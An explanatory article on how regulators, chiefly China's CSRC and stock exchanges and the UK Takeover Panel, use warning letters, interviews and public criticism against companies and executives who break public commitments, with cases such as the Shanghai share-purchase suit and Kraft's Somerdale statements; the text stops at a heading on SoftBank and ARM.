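# Informal regulatory sanctions for breaking public corporate commitments

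## What is a public corporate commitment, and what is an informal sanction?

A public corporate commitment is a public statement by a company, or a person connected with it, that it will or will not do something. For example, a chief executive may announce that she will buy shares in her own firm, an airline may set a date for halving its emissions, or an AI developer may pledge to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Often no statute requires the promise or sets a punishment for breaking it. An informal sanction is an official response to misconduct that doesn't involve a fine or the loss of a licence. A regulator may call the company's managers to an interview, send them a warning letter, order them to explain themselves in public or criticise them by name.

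Regulators regularly use informal sanctions for broken public commitments in securities markets, where investors trade based on what companies and their managers say they will do. Wu Yueheng reported in *违反公开承诺的民事责任与监管路径* (2026), an article on legal liability for breaking such commitments, that listed companies in mainland China and people connected with them had made 103,917 of them by September 2025. It is an open question whether a sanction without a penalty can make anyone keep a public commitment. The question now also applies to AI developers, whose safety pledges are largely voluntary.

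Chinese securities law also uses "commitment" for a type of settlement that has little to do with promises to the market. Firms under investigation for suspected misconduct can commit to the regulator to correct their conduct and compensate investors. *China's regulator clarifies securities and futures market rules* (Zhou, 2025) describes this arrangement as common in overseas markets too.

### Three kinds of commitment

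Companies define commitments broadly. Sifang New Materials, a listed company in Chongqing, has an internal policy on managing commitments (*承诺管理制度*, 2025) that defines a commitment as any guarantee on an important matter made to the public or to regulators. This definition covers promises with very different legal footing, which Wu sorts by content.

Some commitments restate a legal duty or satisfy a regulator. After a major restructuring, a listed company commonly promises to keep its assets, staff and finances independent, which the rules already require. A large shareholder may promise to cover a particular debt because the officials reviewing a fundraising have raised concerns about it.

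Other commitments publicise a contract. When a listed company buys a business, the seller may guarantee a minimum profit and agree to pay compensation if the business earns less. The contract already binds the parties, and the announcement discloses its terms to investors.

Other promises are voluntary. In April 2026, Zhang Yaokun, a shareholder with more than 5% of the Chinese company Huada Technology, announced that he would buy at least 150 million yuan of its shares within six months. He cited confidence in the company's prospects, according to Cailianshe's *A股忽悠式增持再现，证监局出手* (2026), a news report on what followed. An AI safety pledge that no law required is the same kind of promise.

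The type of commitment matters because it shows who can enforce it. A regulator can enforce a legal duty, and a buyer can sue on a contract, but it is much less clear who can enforce a volunteered promise. Some Chinese scholars treat the announcement as an offer that investors accept by buying shares, which would make it a contract. Wu finds this strained because the investing public changes daily, leaving the promisor with no identifiable counterparty, and because people buy shares for many reasons at once, few of which amount to accepting an offer. Wu prefers to call the announcement a unilateral promise, which binds the person who makes it without anyone's acceptance, as a notice offering a reward does.

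Critics object that such a promise gives no particular person the right to demand performance. Wu replies that the promisor can still owe a duty, and that securities law and its regulators can protect the people who relied on the promise. This is reasonable, but it partly concedes the critics' point, because if no single investor can insist that Zhang buy the shares, a public authority has to do so.

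### Why a broken promise is harder to punish than a false statement

An investigator can show that a statement of fact was false by comparing it with the facts on the day the company published it. For example, the controllers of LeTV, a Chinese video-streaming company, promised to sell shares and lend the proceeds to the company interest-free. They lent the money briefly and then took it back, while LeTV's periodic reports stated that they were honouring their commitments. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national securities regulator, was able to punish the false reports because bank records could show that they were false.

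An investigator cannot make that comparison for a promise about the future. Suppose an executive promises to buy shares within six months and buys none. She may have lied from the start, or she may have intended to buy and then lost her financing. The failure alone does not prove that the promise was false when she made it. Wu explains that to punish her for deceiving investors, the CSRC would need clearly preponderant evidence that she knew at the time that she could not perform.

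Evidence that a promise was insincere occasionally turns up, but few insincere promisors will leave evidence as strong as that in a 2025 Shanghai case. The court inferred that two executives had never meant to keep their promise to buy shares, partly because they had no money ready and had used a short-term loan to produce a misleading proof of funds.

Another approach is disclosure-based enforcement, which does not require anyone to establish whether the company was sincere. After the deadline, an official checks the company's conduct against the text of its published promise, then publishes the difference or makes the company publish an explanation of it. This further publication is the main sanction.

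The method needs a promise that someone can check. Zhang promised to buy at least a minimum sum of shares by a deadline. When the period ended in October 2026, he had bought 65.79 million yuan of shares, about 44% of the minimum. The CSRC's Jiangsu office could find a breach from those figures alone. It could not have found one if he had promised only to "support the company".

### Kept, broken, lapsed or revised

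Everyone could see Zhang's shortfall, but many promises end less clearly. Besides keeping or breaking its promise, a company may let the deadline pass without comment, so that outsiders cannot easily tell which it did, or it may openly change the promise before the deadline.

Companies often say nothing about the outcome of a commitment, at least when it is a climate target. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 firms whose emissions targets ended in 2020. They found that 88 firms had failed and that the targets of 320 others, 31% of the total, had "disappeared". Finnair's target was one of those that disappeared. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements in 2020 did not mention its target for that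 year, and the company had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

Most lapsed promises seem to have been broken, though a company may have kept some and forgotten to mention it. Lu used emissions disclosures to estimate for Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability, that almost two-thirds of the companies with "disappeared" absolute targets (those that limit total emissions) had missed them. The count of 88 failures is therefore probably well below the true number. Lu also pointed out that when a company doesn't admit a failure, others lose the chance to learn what went wrong, such as a lack of regulatory support for some technology.

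Silence probably spared these firms little. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Lu (2025), in a summary of the study, reports no significant market reaction to a missed target and no change in the firms' environmental scores. Companies that admitted missing their targets faced few consequences, so outsiders also gave the others little reason to keep their commitments.

Instead of breaking a commitment, a company can openly tell investors that it wants to change the terms, and it may ask them to vote, but the vote gives small shareholders only weak protection. Gong, Cao and Xi (2022), in *无奈的赞成* ("Reluctant approval"), studied Chinese companies whose controlling shareholders asked to alter their commitments. They used an event study, which estimates the effect of news from how far a share price departs from its expected path around the announcement. The changes hurt small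 shareholders, and the share price suffered more when shareholders rejected a change than when they approved it. Small shareholders can therefore expect to lose more money by voting no than by giving in, so their approval is poor evidence that they thought the new terms fair. Revision can also just postpone a breach. The two executives in the Shanghai case got shareholder approval to extend their deadline, then bought nothing.

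### The range of official responses

When an authority does act on a broken promise, it can choose from a range of measures. Their names vary by country, and they are listed below roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Response | What the recipient has to do | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Question letter | Answer in writing; the authority has not yet found any breach | The recipient, and the public if either side publishes the correspondence |
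| Supervisory interview | Attend and account for the conduct | The people in the room, unless the authority publishes its decision |
| Warning letter | Correct the conduct, often with a written report by a deadline | The recipient, and investors if the authority or the company publishes the letter |
| Order to explain publicly | Publish an account of the failure | Everyone |
| Public criticism | Often nothing more; the naming is the sanction | Everyone |
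| Fine | Pay | Usually everyone |
| Ban | Leave a post or a market, for some years or for life | Usually everyone |

With milder informal sanctions, an authority can press a firm quite hard without publicly naming it. In December 2025, Hong Kong's securities regulator and its stock exchange wrote jointly to 13 sponsors, the firms that prepare companies for a stock market listing, to raise concerns about specific cases. Each sponsor had three months to complete a full review of the problems. The public learned of the letters in January, when the regulator issued a circular. HK01's *證監會促保薦人糾正上市申請中的嚴重缺失 去年暫停16宗審理流程* (2026) gives the number of firms but doesn't name them.

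A written warning goes further because the authority has reached a finding. In its two-page warning to the broker GF Securities, *关于对广发证券股份有限公司予以书面警示的决定* (2026), the Shanghai Stock Exchange describes how clients kept trading abnormally after it had told the broker to deal with them, lists the rules the broker broke, and asks for a report on corrective steps within a month.

Authorities also issue warning letters for broken promises. Two investment funds had pledged, in the documents for Shangtai Technology's stock market listing, to announce any sale of their shares three trading days ahead. In 2025, after their holdings had fallen below 5%, they kept selling without notice, and the CSRC's Hebei office sent them warning letters. A warning takes less work to issue than a fine, but it does not always come quickly. Dahe Cailifang's *违规减持上市公司股份!两基金被河北证监局警示* (2026) reported the letters in August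 2026, about a year after the last of those sales.

It also matters who announces a sanction, because a company that announces its own can present its defence at the same time. In February 2026 the US stock exchange NYSE American sent a public warning letter to SRx Health Solutions, which had issued about 7.5 million shares without the approvals that the exchange's rules require. SRx Health Solutions (2026) announced the letter two days later. In the same press release, the company said that its shareholders had consented in writing and that the exchange had judged their consent deficient under unpublished internal guidance.

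The authority writes the text of a public criticism. The Shanghai Stock Exchange has two grades of criticism, a circulated notice of criticism and a more severe public condemnation. Its disciplinary standards (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2025) also allow it to declare a person unfit to be a director for three years or more and to collect punitive payments under its contractual arrangements. These payments are close to a fine, but a stock exchange collects them rather than a government agency.

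An authority also does not have to start with the mildest measure. In February 2026 the CSRC announced proposed sanctions against the broker Tianfeng Securities and its former largest shareholder over illegal financing and poor disclosure. Sing Tao Headline's *中證監對天風證券作行政處罰及市場禁入措施 涉違規向原大股東提供融資* (2026) lists fines totalling 25 million yuan for the two firms and 34.8 million yuan for nine individuals, along with lifetime market bans for three people. For separate failings in the broker's business conduct and internal controls, officials proposed to suspend some of its business and call people in for supervisory interviews. The case involved no broken promise, but it shows that an interview can accompany a fine as well as replace one.

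### What "informal" means

An informal sanction is informal only in that it carries no penalty, and it can still be a written legal decision. Under the CSRC's rules on supervisory measures, *证券期货市场监督管理措施实施办法* (2025), officials must issue a written decision with an official seal even for an interview. The decision must give the facts, the legal basis and the ways to appeal. The recipient can ask for an administrative review or go straight to court, but the measure stays in force in the meantime. Officials may publish most of these decisions, and must publish any order that requires a public explanation.

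"Supervisory measure" is a wider category than "informal sanction", however. The same rules allow the CSRC to suspend a firm's business, stop it paying dividends or make shareholders sell their shares. Chinese law does not class these measures as penalties, but a firm ordered to close a business line is unlikely to consider the order informal.

American agencies use the word "informal" differently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends warning letters to give firms a chance to correct violations voluntarily before it takes enforcement action, according to its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024). An earlier edition called the letters "informal and advisory", meaning that they state the agency's position without committing it to act. A federal appeals court has agreed that the letters are not final decisions, so a company cannot ask a court to review one, according to FDAnews' *FDA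 Warning Letters Are Not Final Actions, Court Rules*. A drug maker in the United States and a listed company in China may therefore receive very similar letters, both without a fine, but only the Chinese company can challenge its letter in court.

Bank supervisors use the term in another way. For the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures and supervises American banks, an informal action is itself a voluntary commitment by a bank's board to fix a problem. *Informal Actions*, a chapter of the FDIC's enforcement manual, describes these commitments as "neither publicly available nor legally enforceable". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a policy in August whose escalation framework also begins with informal actions, such as the memorandum of understanding (OCC, 2026).

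The FDIC uses informal actions when discussions with management or examination findings alone will not be enough. A discussion with management is the least formal response. It may well persuade a bank to change its practices, but it produces no decision that the bank can appeal, and depositors and investors may never hear about it.

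## How does China's securities regulator respond to a broken commitment?

The CSRC usually responds to a broken commitment with a supervisory measure, such as a warning letter, and very rarely with an administrative penalty. This is partly because no Chinese statute makes breaking a commitment an offence in itself. The CSRC has based the duty to keep commitments on lower-ranking rules, and lawyers dispute whether those rules can support the measures it takes.

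The dispute depends on the rank of each rule. The national legislature passes statutes such as the Securities Law, which rank above regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet. Rules that the CSRC issues by decree rank below those regulations, and the CSRC's guidelines, which belong to a class called normative documents, rank lower still. The stock exchanges also have their own rules for listed companies.

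### Where the duty to perform comes from

The legislature added Article 84(2) to the Securities Law in 2019. It requires a listed company or connected person who makes a public commitment to disclose it, and to compensate investors for any loss caused by breaking it. Wu points out that the provision does not answer the most practical questions, including whether investors have to prove fault and how much they can recover. The courts have issued no official interpretation to settle them.

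Article 6 of the CSRC's *Administrative Measures for Information Disclosure by Listed Companies* (2025), in force since 1 July 2025, requires that public commitments be "promptly disclosed and fully fulfilled". It covers the company and its controller, shareholders, directors and senior executives, as well as outsiders who deal with the company, such as acquirers and investors in a bankruptcy reorganisation.

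Article 5 of the same rules requires information that companies disclose voluntarily to be true, accurate and complete, and bars anyone from using it to unduly influence a share price. An executive who announces share purchases only to lift the price would therefore break this rule on the day of the announcement, before any deadline for the purchases. To act that early, though, the CSRC would need evidence that she was insincere.

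Article 6 is a weak basis for acting on a broken commitment to buy shares, because Article 2 limits the rules to how people carry out their disclosure duties, and buying shares is not disclosure. Wu replies that disclosure duties, in a broad sense, include keeping a commitment, because people must disclose whether they have kept it. This argument is strained, since the same reasoning would let a disclosure rule govern almost anything a company has to report. But without Article 6, the CSRC would have no clear rule against breaking a commitment, only one against hiding it.

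### What Guideline No. 4 requires

The most detailed requirements are in the CSRC's Regulatory Guideline for Listed Companies No. 4, dated 27 December 2013. China Law & Practice's *China Securities Regulatory Commission, Regulatory Guidelines for Listed Companies No.4* (2013) described it as a clampdown on companies' "failures to uphold promises". The CSRC has revised it several times, most recently in 2025.

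Companies turn the Guideline into internal policies. Sifang New Materials cites it and the Shanghai exchange's listing rules as a basis for its own policy. The policy requires every commitment to state what the promisor will do, how and by when. Each commitment must also include an assessment of whether the promisor can fulfil it, describe the risks and any guarantee, and state the promisor's liability for a breach. Nobody may promise something that is plainly impossible when the promise is made.

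The policy also bans vague deadlines such as "as soon as possible" or "when the time is right" in many kinds of commitment, including promises to transfer assets to the company or to stop competing with it. The written assessment of the promisor's finances helps later enforcement because officials can compare it with bank records if the promise fails.

Promisors can change some commitments, but under Sifang's policy nobody can change one that the law or the CSRC required or that the promisor declared irrevocable. Profit guarantees in a major restructuring are also fixed, apart from exceptions the CSRC has specified. An executive who resigns is still bound by any commitments she has not yet fulfilled.

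For other commitments, the promisor can propose a substitute or ask for a waiver only with a good reason, such as a change in the law, a natural disaster or proof that keeping the commitment would harm the company. The promisor must disclose the reason, and shareholders then vote on the change, with the promisor and its affiliates abstaining. If shareholders reject the change and the deadline passes, the commitment counts as broken. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's guideline on how listed companies should operate (2023) also requires a majority of the independent directors to approve the change before the board considers it.

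According to Wu, Article 17 of Guideline No. 4 lets the CSRC respond to a broken commitment by ordering the promisor to correct the breach, holding a supervisory interview, issuing a warning letter or ordering a public explanation. Article 170(2) of the Securities Law separately allows the CSRC to order corrections, hold interviews, issue warning letters and take similar measures to prevent market risk and maintain order, but it doesn't specify which violations justify them.

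### What the stock exchanges add

The exchanges discipline promisors separately from the CSRC, although the CSRC must approve their listing rules. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reissued its listing rules with that approval on 24 April 2026, partly to tighten control over the conduct of directors, executives and controlling shareholders.

Under the Shanghai exchange's disciplinary standards, the starting sanction for most broken commitments is a circulated notice of criticism. The exchange can issue one if the breach is serious and either the promisor performed little of the commitment or the failure greatly affected the market. If the sums are large or the promisor did almost nothing, the exchange can move up to public condemnation or declare the person unfit to be a director. It can be more lenient if the promisor performs late but within a reasonable time, or offers a remedy that protects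 the company and its shareholders.

Under the standards, the exchange treats forbidden trades more severely than failures to buy. If a shareholder trades in breach of a public commitment, the exchange can go straight to public condemnation once the trades reach 20 million yuan or 1% of the company's shares, provided the circumstances are serious. An executive who promised to buy 300 million yuan of shares and bought none would face criticism first, and condemnation would be possible only because of aggravating factors. The standards don't explain the difference, but the reason may be that a forbidden sale usually brings the seller money, while an executive who fails to buy keeps what she had.

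Profit guarantees have a separate threshold for public condemnation. The exchange can condemn the seller of a business if the seller has paid less than half of the compensation it owes and the listed company suffers serious loss as a direct result. For the worst breaches of public commitments, the exchange can also collect punitive payments from the company and the people mainly responsible.

Exchange discipline is more likely to be harsh after a CSRC measure, because the exchange can impose a heavier sanction on anyone who received one in the previous 12 months. The exchange can also adopt the facts in the CSRC's decision without investigating them again. Under the exchange's 2023 guideline, a person cannot become an independent director if an exchange has publicly condemned them once, or criticised them three times, within 36 months.

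### The Shanghai share-purchase case

The case of the two executives who never bought the shares they had promised shows how these rules work together. Wu identifies the company only as a Shanghai chemicals business listed in Shenzhen. On 14 June 2021 it announced that its president, Yuan, and the general manager of a subsidiary, Luo, would each buy at least 150 million yuan of its shares within six months.

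They extended the deadline for buying shares twice, finally to 30 September 2022, with approval from the board and the shareholders. They said the pandemic and a criminal case involving the company's controller had made it hard to raise money. When the final deadline passed, the company announced that neither of them had bought any shares or offered a new plan.

On 20 October 2022, less than three weeks after the company's final deadline, the CSRC's Shanghai office sent both executives warning letters under Article 170(2) and recorded the breach in the securities market's integrity database. Two investors, Liu and Zheng, then sued the executives in the Shanghai Financial Court, arguing that they had bought shares because of the promise.

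The investors relied on Article 85 of the Securities Law, which is attractive to claimants because it makes people with disclosure duties liable for false statements even if they were not at fault. But the court first had to find that the promise was a false statement. The Supreme People's Court defines false statements to include untrue financial data, other important information that does not match the facts, and disclosures that mislead by leaving something out. A plan to buy shares is not financial data, and there were not yet any facts about the purchases to check it against. The executives had also disclosed both extensions.

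The court solved this problem by inferring from the executives' conduct what they had intended when they made the promise. They had no money ready at the start and made no real effort to raise any during the extensions. When the exchange questioned them, they used a short-term loan to obtain a certificate of a bank deposit, which gave a false picture of their funds. The court also found no factual basis for their excuses. It concluded that they had never intended to buy, so the announcement had been false and misleading from the beginning.

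The exchange's questions did not lead the executives to buy anything, but the executives replied with a misleading certificate that became evidence against them in court.

On 25 April 2025 the court ordered the executives to pay Liu 506,130.96 yuan and Zheng 277,406.42 yuan. The company owed nothing, because the executives had made the promise and were responsible for disclosing it accurately. Together the awards equal about 0.26% of the sum the executives had promised to spend, and they came two and a half years after the warning letters. Wu expects other investors to face similar difficulties, since they know less than the promisor, struggle to prove their case, pay high legal costs and cannot be sure of recovering anything.

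The judgment also leaves unclear whether honest promisors are liable. Article 84(2) provides for compensation when a broken commitment causes loss, and does not require dishonesty. The court, however, awarded compensation for a false statement, and it could find the statement false only because the promise was insincere. An investor could not use the same reasoning against an executive who meant to buy and then lost her financing. Wu suggests that such a case might be a wrong for which no statute sets specific rules, so a court would have to work out the conditions of liability itself.

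### 509 measures and three penalties

The warning letters in the Shanghai case were typical of the CSRC's approach. Wu searched Yidong (易董), an online platform, for supervisory measures that the CSRC and its local offices took over unfulfilled public commitments. The search found 509 announcements from 27 December 2013, when Guideline No. 4 took effect, to 1 September 2025. Wu found only three administrative penalties.

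The CSRC penalized LeTV for falsely reporting that its controllers were keeping their promise to lend it money. In October 2024, it penalized the listed company Century Huatong (世纪华通) for announcing that a subsidiary had earned more than its guaranteed profit, when the subsidiary had inflated its profits and missed the target. In both cases the CSRC punished a false report about whether someone had kept a commitment, and it could check that report against financial records.

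The remaining penalty, from May 2022, is more controversial. Shanghai Yingyi, a shareholder of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec, had promised to announce its plans before selling shares but sold without doing so. The CSRC found both a disclosure violation and an illegal sale, and punished Yingyi for the illegal sale because that carried the heavier penalty. Critics questioned whether breaking a promise that no law had required could make a sale illegal.

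Wu found no similar penalty after that case. The warning letters to the two funds that sold Shangtai Technology shares without notice fit this finding, although the cases are not identical because those funds held less than 5% of the company by then.

The 509 announcements equal about 0.5% of the 103,917 commitments on record, but this does not establish that promisors almost always keep their word. The announcements leave out every broken commitment that officials missed or decided not to pursue, and several may concern the same commitment.

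The total of 103,917 commitments is no better as a denominator. It averages about 19 for each of the 5,444 companies listed on the mainland market at the end of October 2025, according to Caixin's *China Proposes Sweeping New Rules to Tighten Listed Company Oversight* (2025). Many of these commitments may not be due yet, and some have no end date, such as a promise to keep a company's finances independent. Others date from a reform of share ownership in the 2000s, years before the period that Wu searched for measures.

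When the CSRC acts, it uses supervisory measures far more often than penalties. There were about 170 announcements of supervisory measures for every penalty, although this ratio is rough because it compares announcements with cases. Wu describes the approach as "heavy on measures, light on penalties" (重措施,轻处罚) and defends it on several grounds.

Measures are quicker to impose than penalties. The CSRC has a year to decide on a penalty after opening a case, and can extend this by six months at a time. A quick measure might persuade the promisor to perform late or compensate investors, which Wu considers more useful than a fine after a long investigation. Measures also require fewer staff and limit official interference in voluntary promises. Investors can use a measure as evidence when they sue.

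The Shanghai case supports some of these arguments better than others. The warning letters came quickly and put an official finding on record before the investors sued. But Wu reports no late purchases or voluntary compensation after the letters, and the two investors had to go to court to get their awards.

### The rules in force since June 2026

The CSRC has since replaced its 2008 trial rules on supervisory measures with new rules that took effect on 30 June 2026 (CSRC Decree No. 231; State Council, 2026). The new rules name 14 measures and leave room for others, but they require officials to warn the recipient in advance for only some of the measures.

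| Measures | Must officials give prior notice and a chance to respond? |
|---|---|
| Order to correct; supervisory interview; warning letter; order to explain publicly; order to report regularly; order to carry out more internal compliance checks | No |
| Order to discipline staff; finding that a person is unsuitable for a post; order to replace managers or limit their rights; limits on business; order to transfer shares or limits on shareholders' rights; limits on dividends and pay; limits on the use of a firm's own funds; limits on transferring property | Yes, except in some emergencies |
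| Other measures under laws, regulations or CSRC rules | Yes, if they greatly affect the recipient's rights or duties, with the same emergency exceptions |

For the measures that need prior notice, officials must tell the recipient what they plan to do, the facts they rely on and the rule they are applying. The recipient has five working days to ask to respond and ten working days from receiving the notice to submit a response. Officials must check the recipient's points and accept those that are well founded. The rules do not require an oral hearing. In an emergency, officials can take the recipient's views on the spot or electronically, and can skip this step if they cannot reach the recipient.

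None of the four responses in Guideline No. 4 requires prior notice, so an executive who breaks a commitment could first learn of the CSRC's finding from the warning letter. The CSRC must still have evidence to support the letter, and the decision normally has to pass an internal legal review.

Officials have six months from the start of the procedure to decide on a measure, and senior officials can extend this by up to six months at a time. The CSRC generally loses the power to act if nobody discovers a violation within two years, unless the violation's effects continue. If a violation is continuous, the two years start when it ends.

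The two-year limit could help people who let a commitment lapse quietly. Suppose a deadline passes in July 2026 and nobody notices the failure until August 2028. The promisor could argue that the violation happened on the day of the deadline, so the CSRC is too late. The CSRC could reply that the violation continues until the promise is kept. The rules do not settle this. Sifang's policy reduces the risk of such a lapse by requiring the company to disclose progress on commitments in its periodic reports.

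When officials publish a measure, they must withhold details that would reveal secrets or private information or could endanger market stability. They can also notify the recipient's employer, its controlling shareholder, an industry association or the bodies that investigate misconduct by officials and Communist Party members. A notice to those investigators could worry a manager at a state-owned company more than the warning letter.

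An appeal does not suspend a measure, so it offers little protection against an order to explain publicly. By the time a court cancels the order, investors may already have read the company's explanation.

The rules also limit how far the CSRC can combine sanctions, which makes the choice between a supervisory measure and an administrative penalty more important. Once it has imposed a penalty such as a fine, it normally cannot add a measure such as a warning letter for the same violation. It can make an exception when it needs to act quickly against a risk or to protect investors.

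### Can a guideline create a sanction?

Article 3 of the new rules bars normative documents from creating supervisory measures. Guideline No. 4 is a normative document, and its Article 17 lists measures for broken commitments. The CSRC therefore cannot rely on Article 17 alone when it sends a warning letter.

The CSRC had reason to avoid relying on the Guideline even before 2026. The 2008 trial rules covered only measures that came from laws, regulations and CSRC rules, which implied the limit that Article 3 now states explicitly. Chinese courts also decide administrative cases based on laws and regulations, with reference to rules, and the relevant statute does not mention normative documents. Wu thinks this may explain why the Shanghai office cited Article 170(2) of the Securities Law in 2022 instead of the Guideline.

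Officials can still use every measure in Article 17 if they cite a higher-ranking rule. Article 170(2) lists orders to correct, interviews and warning letters. It doesn't list orders to explain publicly, but it allows similar measures, and the 2026 rules do list those orders. The Guideline can still govern what a commitment should contain and how a promisor can change it, because Article 3 restricts only the creation of measures.

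Officials need to identify a violation as well as a measure. The 2026 rules allow measures against people who have broken securities rules, and in other situations that laws, regulations or CSRC rules specify. Since the Securities Law does not directly forbid breaking a commitment, the clearest violation is of Article 6 of the 2025 disclosure rules. A well-founded warning letter would cite Article 6 for the duty to keep the commitment and Article 170(2) of the Securities Law for the power to issue the letter.

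A promisor could challenge both parts of this argument in court. She could argue that a disclosure rule like Article 6 cannot create a duty to buy shares, and that Article 170(2) gives the CSRC a general power without saying when the CSRC may use it. Wu defends the use of Article 170(2) by arguing that modern administrative law puts more weight on letting agencies do their work, and that these measures mainly correct and educate without directly imposing duties or removing rights.

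This defence works best for a plain warning. An order to correct or explain publicly does impose a duty. Even a warning does more than educate, since it can enter the integrity database and lead to heavier discipline from the exchange. The more these consequences matter to recipients, the stronger their case for requiring a clearer legal basis.

A State Council regulation could provide one, because Article 3 accepts regulations as a source of measures. Wu suggests adding the duty to perform commitments to either the planned regulation on listed companies or a future revision of the Securities Law. Caixin reported that the CSRC published a draft of the regulation on 5 December 2025 and accepted comments until 5 January 2026.

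The draft has 74 articles on matters such as corporate governance, disclosure and mergers. According to the CSRC's explanatory note, it would let officials order corrections and suspend or stop mergers and restructurings. It would also set specific penalties for misusing a company's funds or guarantees and for helping a company falsify its accounts. The note does not mention public commitments, so the draft may not settle the question even if it becomes law.

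The regulation was still unfinished in October 2026. According to National Business Daily (2026), the CSRC's chair, Wu Qing, told a financial forum in Beijing on 19 October that the commission would speed up work on issuing it.

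## How do authorities elsewhere hold companies to announced plans?

Britain, South Korea and the United States all have rules that deal directly with announced plans, so their officials have less need than the CSRC to rely on a general duty of disclosure. British takeover rules separate a bidder's binding promises from statements of its current intentions. South Korea's stock exchange gives penalty points to companies that reverse an announced decision. In the United States, the FDA requires drug companies to report every year on studies they agreed to carry out after approval, and it publishes their progress.

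### Kraft and the Somerdale factory

Britain tightened its rules after the American food company Kraft bought the chocolate maker Cadbury. In 2007 Cadbury had announced that it would close its Somerdale factory, near Keynsham in south-west England, and move production to Poland. Kraft Foods (2009) made its interest in Cadbury public on 7 September, after Cadbury's board rejected its proposal. The news report *Kraft rapped for Cadbury takeover* quotes Kraft's statement that it believed it would be "in a position to continue to operate the Somerdale facility". Kraft repeated this several times over the following months.

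A week after its offer closed, Kraft announced that the factory would have to shut after all. According to *UK Takeover Panel update on its expectations* (2024), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, Kraft said that Cadbury's plans were too far advanced and would have cost too much to reverse.

The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British companies, publicly criticised Kraft on 26 May 2010. It had last used this sanction in 2007, according to the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance (2010). Rule 19.1 of the Panel's code required statements made during a bid to meet "the highest standards of care and accuracy". The Panel's staff took this to mean that a bidder who states a belief must hold it honestly (a subjective test) and have a reasonable basis for it (an objective test).

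Kraft passed the subjective test but failed the objective one. It had not known the details of the planned closure or of Cadbury's investment in its new Polish plants. AP's *U.K. Criticizes Kraft On Cadbury* reports that Kraft learned in January that the closure was well advanced and that Cadbury was already moving equipment and staff out. Kraft still did not ask for more information or withdraw its statement.

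The objective test makes it much easier to act against a company for a careless promise. Unlike the court in the Shanghai share-purchase case, the Panel could accept that the promise was sincere and still find a breach, because it only had to show what Kraft had failed to find out before making it.

Kraft committed the breach by making the statement, not by closing the factory. The Panel would have had no grounds for its criticism if Kraft had studied the closure plans carefully, had good reason to think it could reverse them, and then changed its mind.

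The Somerdale factory closed despite the criticism. Kraft's executive vice president, Marc Firestone, said the company had "never made a promise or a commitment" to keep it open and had only stated a belief. He also said Kraft would not appeal, so that everyone could put the matter behind them.

Lazard, the bank that had advised Kraft, escaped public criticism. But the Panel announced on the day it criticised Kraft that Peter Kiernan, a senior Lazard banker who had worked on the bid, had withdrawn as a candidate to run the Panel's staff.

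Kraft later made further commitments about Cadbury, and a committee of MPs asked the UK Government to monitor them. The government agreed but said it had limited powers to make Kraft comply or even supply information.

### Undertakings and statements of intention

The Panel first responded by writing the objective test into its rules on bidders' intentions. This did not settle whether a bidder had made a promise in the first place, the question Firestone's defence had raised. The problem recurred in 2014, when the American drug company Pfizer tried to buy its British rival AstraZeneca. Fortune (2016) recalls that Pfizer made a "rather woolly" statement of long-term commitment to the UK and then claimed that it was legally binding. Pfizer's chief executive later admitted to members of parliament that he expected job cuts.

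The Takeover Panel decided to split bidders' statements into two classes with separate requirements (*RS 2014/2*, 2014). A post-offer undertaking is a binding commitment to do or not do something after the takeover. A post-offer intention statement describes the bidder's current plans. The table gives the main terms from the Panel's rulebook, *The Takeover Code* (2016), as it stood in April 2019.

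| | Post-offer undertaking (Rule 19.5) | Post-offer intention statement (Rule 19.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Does a bidder have to make one? | No | Yes, on subjects such as jobs, sites, research and pensions |
| What standard applies when the bidder makes it? | It must be specific and precise, set a date or period, and allow an objective assessment | It must state the bidder's intention accurately and rest on reasonable grounds |
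| Can the bidder change course? | Only if a condition stated in the undertaking applies and the Panel consents | Yes, but for 12 months, or another period it has specified, it must consult the Panel and announce the change with reasons |
| How does it report? | In writing at least once a year, with publication in whole or in part | In a published confirmation at the end of the period |

The rules for undertakings block several ways of escaping one. A bidder cannot make performance depend on its own directors' judgement. It must state any conditions prominently and must not cause an event that would excuse it from the undertaking. For example, a bidder that promised to keep a factory open unless a certain contract ended could not cancel the contract and then close the factory. The bidder's board must also approve each progress report, and a director must sign it.

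The Panel can require a bidder to appoint a supervisor, who monitors compliance with the undertaking and reports to the Panel. The bidder pays the supervisor, but the supervisor must be independent of the bidder, and the Panel must approve both the supervisor and the terms of appointment. The Panel can therefore check the company's account without using its own staff.

A bidder may still make a commitment in another form, such as a private contract, but it must consult the Panel first, and its announcements must normally make clear that the Panel cannot enforce the commitment as an undertaking. Under these rules, Kraft and its critics would have had little reason to argue over whether its statement was a promise, because the form of the statement would have shown this.

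The rules might not have kept Somerdale open, though, because Kraft could have made a statement of intention instead of giving an undertaking. It could then have closed the factory after consulting the Panel and explaining its reasons publicly. But Kraft would have had to study Cadbury's plans before speaking, which might have stopped it from raising the workers' hopes.

Many bidders have announced such changes. The law firm HSF Kramer mentions Vermeg, which revised its plans for Lombard Risk Management after the business performed worse than expected, and numerous bidders that cut jobs or pay during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Panel does not object if a bidder changes its plans after a real change in circumstances. But it will look again at whether the original statement met the required standard, and HSF Kramer thinks some hindsight is inevitable in that review.

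The Panel monitors intention statements by asking each bidder to list all those in its offer document and checking press reports against the list. This only works if bidders state something definite, which they had learned to avoid doing. They often said they would respect employees' existing legal rights, or that they had seen too little of the company to form a detailed strategy.

The Takeover Panel now expects every bidder to have specific intentions and to disclose them, according to HSF Kramer's explanation of *Panel Bulletin 7* (2024). The Panel will not accept a bidder's claim that it intends only to hold a strategic review, or that expected job cuts are too small to mention. A bidder that plans a review must at least say what the review will cover and what it expects the review to find.

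If a bidder breaks an undertaking, the Panel can seek a court order (Conventus Law, 2016). It can also impose disciplinary measures, such as public criticism, for any breach of the code. The harshest measure, cold-shouldering, is a public statement that someone is unlikely to follow the code, after which regulated financial firms may not act for that person in a takeover.

### SoftBank and ARM

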